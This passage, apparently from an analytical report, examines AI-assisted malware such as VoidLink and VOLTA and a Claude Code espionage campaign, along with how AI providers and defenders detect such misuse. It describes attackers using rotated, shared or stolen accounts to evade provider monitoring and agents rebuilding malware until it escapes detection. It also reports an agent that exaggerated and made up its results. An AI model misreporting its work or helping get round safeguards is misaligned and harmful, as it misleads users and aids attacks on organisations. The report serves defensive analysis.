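The script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED," which suggested to Huntress that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chat until the model produced a version that worked. The attacker had also left in a made-up server name that the model had probably supplied as an example. The script also produced a neatly designed web page summarising the theft, which a thief would have little need for. A person could have written any of these, but together they are good evidence that the attacker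 used AI.

Huntress wrote that in this incident AI "isn't changing the game by any means." The attacker got in with stolen login details and used existing tools for much of the rest of the attack. The AI-written script saved some programming at most, whereas VoidLink might have taken far longer to build, or never existed, without AI.

A capable group may also use AI for only a small part of its software. The security company Kaspersky described a group it calls Armored Likho, which attacked government agencies and the electricity industry in Russia, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Kaspersky concluded that AI had generated the group's loaders, the small programs that fetch and start the main malware. It based this conclusion on long comments and emojis in the code, which Rath had also used to recognise AI-written scripts before VoidLink.

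Kaspersky did not extend this conclusion to the main malware, which steals passwords and documents. That distinction is easy to miss in the headline of SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (2026), although the article mentions AI's role in the first-stage programs. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the group had "likely" made those programs with help from AI.

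The evidence in all three cases is weaker than for VoidLink because it is based mainly on how the code looks. Comments in the code can show that a model probably wrote a passage, but not who designed the program or how much of the rest the model wrote. For VoidLink, Check Point could also compare the code with a plan and rules that came before it.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

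People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while the agent did most of the work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work during an attack. This is not comparable with Check Point's finding that AI wrote almost all of VoidLink, which is about a program's code. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the agent's requests, but did not publish a calculation.

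The campaign also involved little new malware. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, and most of their own programming went into connecting those tools to the agent. By contrast, AI wrote the VoidLink malware but apparently took no part in attacks with it.

Anthropic found that the agent often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported. VoidLink's developer would have faced a similar problem if their coding agent had reported a broken module as finished.

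Anthropic had some of the evidence that Check Point lacked, because the attackers were using its service and it could see what they asked the agent to do. But it could not see what they did with other companies' models, and outsiders cannot examine its records. Anthropic believes the campaign was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale largely without human intervention. This is compatible with Check Point's claim, since VoidLink was a piece of software and the campaign was an attack.

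### AI inside the malware

VOLTA is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, payment details and other private data from a victim's computer. Fetterman (2026) described it for Cisco Talos on 31 October in *Appraisal by AI*. After stealing the data, VOLTA can send information about the victim to a language model, which writes a report ranking the victim's assets by how much money they might bring.

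VOLTA contains both its instructions to the model and the names of the models it calls, which is very direct evidence that it uses AI. That evidence doesn't show who wrote VOLTA, and a person could have written all of its code. By contrast, AI wrote VoidLink, but VoidLink can run without AI.

According to The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026), VOLTA's developer probably either offers customers a kit for making their own copies or builds a copy for each order. Customers would then get the rankings of victims without knowing anything about AI or programming. VoidLink's developer, by contrast, had to decide what to build and direct an agent through a large project.

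An earlier program resembled VOLTA. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Dolphin X Stealer Employs AI Profiling to Prioritize Targets* described an infostealer whose seller advertised a similar ranking function on a criminal forum.

NIK C2 is closer to VoidLink, since it is also a framework with an implant and a control server. Raghuprasad (2026) explains in *NIK C2*, another Cisco Talos report, that an operator can have an OpenAI model analyse stolen data during an intrusion. Because the framework's functions grew so quickly over three versions, Raghuprasad attributes it to a technically proficient team with earlier malware experience.

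A team may well have built NIK C2, but fast development is no longer good evidence of that. VoidLink was also built quickly, which was one reason Check Point concluded that AI had done most of the development.

CLOSEDQUORUM gives AI more control than VoidLink does. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) presented it in September as the first reported implant with autonomous AI control. The AI runs inside the malware and can carry out parts of an attack without an operator.

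Cisco Talos found VOLTA and CLOSEDQUORUM using CAIRN, which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as a research toolkit for finding and tracking malware with AI built in. A search for this kind of malware would probably miss VoidLink, because the finished program does not appear to use a model. Counts of known cases therefore do not reliably show whether criminals more often build AI into their malware or use AI to write it.

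### Was VoidLink the first?

None of the earlier cases clearly contradicts Check Point. FunkSec's ransomware appeared a year before VoidLink but was far less sophisticated, and the campaign Anthropic reported relied mostly on existing software.

Arkanix, another infostealer, appeared closer in time to VoidLink. Its developer promoted it in late 2025 and dropped it two months after launch, according to ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026), which summarises research by Kaspersky. Arkanix was more than a short script, as the developer offered customers a dashboard and two tiers of service. But the evidence suggests only that AI may have helped to write it.

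"First documented" refers only to what researchers have found and published. Somebody may have finished a sophisticated framework with AI before VoidLink, and an earlier example could still come to light. Check Point Research asked how many others people had built with AI without leaving any trace of its use.

The claim also depends on what counts as advanced. VoidLink had many functions and solid engineering, but Rath saw no new technique in it, so someone who expects advanced malware to use new techniques might not call it advanced. AI would also have done less of the work than Check Point believes if the developer reused much of a version 1.0 that people had written.

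Check Point's more cautious wording, "one of the first known examples," avoids most of these problems. The stronger wording is still reasonable given what was publicly known in January 2026, because no earlier case combined such a capable program with such good evidence that AI had written most of it.

### What most forum users were doing

VoidLink's developer was unusually thorough in planning the work. Check Point Research found in its March 2026 digest that most people on criminal forums still made unstructured requests. Some asked a model for several kinds of malware at once, without the separate tasks and tests in VoidLink's plan.

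Others wanted to run AI models on their own computers. Forum users estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, and many were disappointed with the results. One seller of attack tools called it "more of a burden than something productive."

Check Point did not count the users or requests in each group, so "most" is the researchers' impression. The digest also covers only January and February 2026, and criminals may have changed their habits since then.

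A Cisco Talos report of 4 August 2026 drew on a large collection of logs from people using AI for crime or to look for security flaws. Coding agents and similar tools keep these logs on the computers where people use them. The logs show how people worked more directly than forum posts, which mostly show what people chose to discuss. They are still a biased sample, since careful people are less likely to leave logs where researchers can find them.

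Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Beginners produced working tools with few functions and struggled to improve them. More skilled users built "highly effective platforms for compromise." This finding is consistent with Check Point's view that VoidLink's developer contributed real expertise, although we can't infer from it how much expertise VoidLink required.

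### Later projects built with agents

One project in the Talos report was built in a similar way to VoidLink. Its operator, who probably spoke French, kept a permanent file of instructions for a coding agent, including coding conventions and a requirement to do research before writing code for a new service. The agent helped build tools for stealing login details and other secrets from vulnerable web servers.

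The result was much rougher than VoidLink. Cisco Talos found duplicated code, exaggerated claims and functions that did not work as advertised, and judged the operator to be a beginner or intermediate programmer. It was still harmful, as one folder of collected material held 3,048 source code files. Written instructions for an agent are not enough to produce something as good as VoidLink. The difference may be due to the operator's skill, the model or the quality of the instructions.

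Talos also recovered conversations from a project to build a bulk email system. That system was not malware, but the conversations contain the kind of detail that is missing for VoidLink. The operator often asked for a result and left the agent to work out how to achieve it. The agent then spent much of its time fixing faults that its earlier changes had caused. VoidLink's missing conversation may show the same pattern, which would fit the repeated attempts that Elastic found in the rootkit code.

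A case that Sophos, a security company, described in 2026 is closer to VoidLink in purpose. Sophos found a repository of attack tools that included a program for exploring networks and a lab for repeatedly developing malware and testing it against three companies' security products. Sophos says AI partly generated some of the scripts, which is a weaker claim than Check Point makes about VoidLink.

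Rapid7, another security company, found an open directory on a server that an attacker was using to test and deliver malware with help from generative AI. Check Point made its discovery in much the same way. The server Rapid7 found shows how the attacker prepared and distributed malicious files, while VoidLink's documents mainly show how someone planned and built a framework.

Trend Micro obtained session logs from someone who controlled a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, by giving an AI requests in Russian. The AI sent all the commands to the control system. The logs are a clearer record of how a person and an AI worked together than Check Point has for VoidLink, but they mostly cover operating malware rather than building it.

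VoidLink still stands out in December 2026, though less than it did in January. Using a coding agent to make attack tools is no longer remarkable in itself, and some later cases have better records of what people asked the AI to do. But none of these cases combines a large, sophisticated framework, a detailed plan written before the code, and source code that researchers could compare with that plan.

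Some of the skilled users in the Talos report may have built software as good as VoidLink. Others may have done so without leaving logs or open directories for researchers to find. The VoidLink case is so well documented in large part because the developer made an unusual number of mistakes for someone with such a capable program.

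## What does the case mean for AI companies and defenders?

To stop a project like VoidLink, an AI company would have to recognise its purpose across many requests, most of which could pass for ordinary programming. Defenders have an easier task in one respect, because they can watch what a program does on their servers, whoever wrote it. The case matters most to analysts, who used to treat a large, well-made program as a sign of a well-funded team.

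### What an AI company can see

Check Point Research could not tell whether the developer asked for a plan first to save effort or to avoid refusals. Its report does not name the underlying model, so it is unclear whose safeguards failed, if any did. ByteDance may know which model the developer used and whether anyone at the company noticed the project, but it does not appear to have responded publicly.

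Two companies may have had a chance to notice VoidLink's development. *Unveiling Trae*, a study by the security firm Unit 221B of an earlier edition of TRAE, found that the tool collected extensive data about how people used it. If VoidLink's developer used another company's model, that company would have processed the requests, but ByteDance, which makes TRAE, would have known more about the account. Neither the data ByteDance kept about this project nor the data a model's maker could have seen is public.

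A model can refuse a request that is plainly for malware, but a request that would also make sense in a legitimate product is harder to judge. For example, a company might ask an agent for a web page that lists all its computers and lets technicians copy files from them, because many businesses use software like this to manage employees' laptops. An attacker might want the same page. The main difference is whether the computers' owners have agreed, and the code does not show that. VoidLink's dashboard, message formats and test reports were mostly ordinary work like this. Its rootkits were not, although security researchers also write rootkits to test defences.

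A filter that checks one request at a time therefore has to block some legitimate work or let some malicious work through. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic handles this on its most capable models. The company blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. Customers who want help with work that could serve either attackers or defenders must go through a verification programme.

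Anthropic also looks at what an account does over time. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 of them had used its models to develop malware. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

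The researchers add these three parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Multiplying makes the whole score zero if any part is zero, so a user with obvious bad intentions and working malware would count as harmless until somebody found a victim. As far as Check Point knew, VoidLink's developer was in that position in December, but would still have scored well above zero with the additive formula.

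The score might not have been high enough to stand out, however. The riskiest accounts in the study were those that used AI inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one computer to another scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Writing malware was so common that it did little to distinguish the most dangerous users. VoidLink's developer apparently used AI only to build the program, so they might have looked much like hundreds of others.

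The study also cannot show how many malicious users Anthropic missed. It covers only accounts the company had caught, and only those with enough detail to classify.

### When one account is not one person

Account-level monitoring works best when each user has one account and uses one company's models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described attackers who register accounts automatically, replace them when a provider closes them, and share pools of accounts through a single connection. Attackers may then spread one project over many accounts, and several people may work through the same account.

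Stolen access causes a different problem, because the thief's requests appear to come from the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes thefts of API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. According to SecurityBrief US, Google found an intruder who had switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account.

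Attackers may also use different models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company sees only part of it. Nothing published suggests that VoidLink's developer shared accounts, stole keys or switched between models, but these practices limit what any provider could promise about similar projects in the future.

Evidence from outside the chats can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) linked several ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the company had seen the users post evidence of their activities in the groups' Telegram channel. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the starting points for its investigations. Check Point had material that could have helped a provider in this way, including dates, file names and a summary of the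 developer's opening request. Its January report does not mention sharing any of this with ByteDance or a model's maker.

Even a successful investigation might have come too late. The developer had a working implant after about a week, and closing the account after that would have slowed further development without disabling existing copies.

### Can analysts still judge a group by its code?

The researchers who discovered VoidLink overestimated how many people had built it. Analysts had good reason to associate a large, polished program with a large, well-funded group, because such a program used to take thousands of hours of skilled work, which few individuals could do or pay for. An AI agent can now do most of that work, so a program's size is much weaker evidence of how many people built it.

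Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its September cases, writing that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." It attributes the operation with the stolen keys to one French-speaking person, who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for personal data that held tens of millions of records. It traced another operation, which targeted about 50 organisations, to a group in China that included two undergraduates.

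These are selected cases, and Anthropic writes that they are not typical of how people misuse its models. The company can see how someone used its models, which is more than Check Point could see for VoidLink. But it could still mistake several people sharing an account for one person.

Figures from Guru and colleagues support this. The typical account in their study used AI for 16 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers think that five years earlier, such a range might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation. They also found only a weak correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

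Good code is still worth noticing, because a capable program is dangerous whoever wrote it. But an analyst who wants to know how many people are behind it needs other evidence, such as signs that several people were logged in at once, or payments to staff. Even VoidLink's three levels of user, which Cisco Talos took as a sign of an organisation with managers or lawyers, are weaker evidence than they seem, because business software often has such levels and a model might have suggested them.

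Analysts who have learned how much one person can do with AI may make the opposite mistake and assume that every AI-written program has a lone developer. Large groups use AI too, and the developer of VoidLink may have worked for one.

### Should analysts assume that AI was involved?

In the summary of its March digest, Check Point Research recommends treating AI-assisted development as a possibility from the outset. Later in the digest, it goes further and makes AI involvement "a default working assumption," even when nothing in the malware points to it.

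The milder version might have helped prevent the mistake in January. According to the digest, Check Point's researchers first attributed VoidLink to a team because of its architecture and quality. If they had considered AI from the start, they might have asked sooner whether such a program still needed a team.

Under the stronger version, analysts would assume AI involvement even without any sign of it, so a lack of signs could never change their minds. Their reports would also be harder to use, because readers could not tell whether "AI-assisted" was a finding or an assumption.

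By September 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was making the still broader assumption that all threat actors use AI "in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). That is quite plausible, but it covers both a criminal who has a chatbot correct an email and one who has an agent write a whole framework, so an analyst who starts from it still has to work out what the AI did.

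Knowing whether AI helped write a piece of malware would change little for most defenders. If a bicycle shop finds malware on its server, the owner has to disconnect the server, find out how the intruder got in, change the passwords and restore the data from a clean copy, whether or not AI helped write the malware.

Knowing about AI is more useful for judging how long a defence will last. Security products recognise some malware by features of files that researchers have already examined, and this stops working when the files change. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild it if it was detected. A company facing such a group cannot rely on an old list of known files. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory."

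But defenders can observe rapid change without knowing its cause. Rath saw new functions arrive on VoidLink's server every day, well before he learned that an agent was writing them. Check Point's advice therefore helps with attribution more than with defence. In practice, it is useful mainly as a warning to expect new versions sooner than a human team could produce them.

### Recognising AI-written malware

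Analysts who want evidence that AI wrote a program have to look in the code, and much of that evidence may be gone by the time they get it. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. In scripts, Kaye looks for comments describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Compiling a program removes the comments, but she can still look for log messages with a uniform structure and good grammar.

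Kaye does not think that every program with these features comes from a model. She also points to the placeholder names from online example code that often appear in malware. They once suggested that the author had copied the example by hand, but now a model may have supplied it. Tools that deliberately scramble code make its origin even harder to determine, and she finds it difficult to tell whether a person or an AI devised a new way of scrambling it.

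Some mistakes are stronger evidence of AI use than a tidy style. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a program that criminals had written to exploit an unknown flaw in a system administration tool. The program included a severity rating for the flaw that nobody had issued and that a model had apparently made up. This rating, the many explanatory notes and the textbook formatting gave Google high confidence that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw. A person could easily have written tidy notes, but had little reason to invent an official-looking score.

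Kaye said that, to her knowledge, she had not yet taken apart malware written entirely by AI in her current job, and she gave VoidLink as an example. She works mainly on advertising fraud, so she may not receive such programs. An analyst could also examine a compiled program like VoidLink without realising that an agent had written it.

### Detecting VoidLink on a server

Defenders could still detect VoidLink even though an AI wrote it. Sysdig reported on 16 January that they could do so at runtime, by watching what programs do while they run. Monitoring software can raise an alarm when a program behaves suspiciously, even if nobody has seen that program before.

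Sysdig says its customers and users of Falco, an open-source monitoring program, already had rules that would detect VoidLink. These rules look for general kinds of behaviour, so they did not depend on knowing that AI had written the code.

Sysdig based this on its analysis of the samples and gives no detection rate from real attacks or count of false alarms. False alarms are a difficulty because some legitimate programs behave in similar ways, though the Falco rule lets users list exceptions. VoidLink's developer also designed it to avoid security products, so later versions might have been harder to catch.

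Sysdig's other recommendations are familiar. It advises companies to limit what programs in the cloud are allowed to do, check for unexpected changes to the core of the operating system, and replace the passwords and keys on any infected machine. None of the attackers in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic found that they got in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and devices missing updates.

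Defenders may have less time to react, though. ITPro describes an attack that Google investigated, in which AI agents helped the attackers break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A company that reviews its alarms once a day could miss the whole attack. Those attackers used AI during the attack, which nobody has reported for VoidLink. The case is therefore more a reason to respond faster in general than to adopt any particular defence against AI-written malware.

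### How common is this kind of work?

The VoidLink case is weak evidence of how many people build malware this way. Check Point learned how the developer had worked only because of the exposed server, and nobody knows how often such mistakes happen. One known case would suggest about two such projects if half of all developers who worked this way exposed their files, but about 200 if only one in 200 did.

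Leaks are also more likely to expose careless people. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers with attackers' logs, code and stolen files, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The attackers had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model.

Investigators sometimes find AI-assisted malware without a leak. Greig (2026), in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, reports that the security company Bitdefender began with a suspicious infection at a government institution and, after months of work, uncovered seven families of malware. Bitdefender concluded that the attackers had used AI at various points in developing them. Such investigations have their own bias, since they find only malware that someone has used against a victim and an investigator has noticed.

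Providers' figures can't replace a count either. The 560 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study came from one company and included people who wanted help with a short script. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A random sample of malware would help only if analysts could reliably tell which programs AI had written, and VoidLink showed that they sometimes cannot.

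### What the sources have to sell

Most of what is known about VoidLink comes from companies that sell security products or services, and they benefit when customers believe there is a serious new threat. Check Point announced a new "era" of AI-generated malware based on this case, and Sysdig recommended monitoring software that it sells. AI companies also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, but outsiders cannot check that.

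This is a reason to look closely at the broadest claims, but not to dismiss the evidence. Check Point publicly corrected its first account of VoidLink, although the corrected story also attracted more attention. Competitors have an incentive to find each other's mistakes, and Cisco Talos reported victims that Check Point had not seen. Other researchers can test Sysdig's detection rule and compare its file fingerprints with their own samples. They have much less evidence with which to test Check Point's account of how the developer used the agent.
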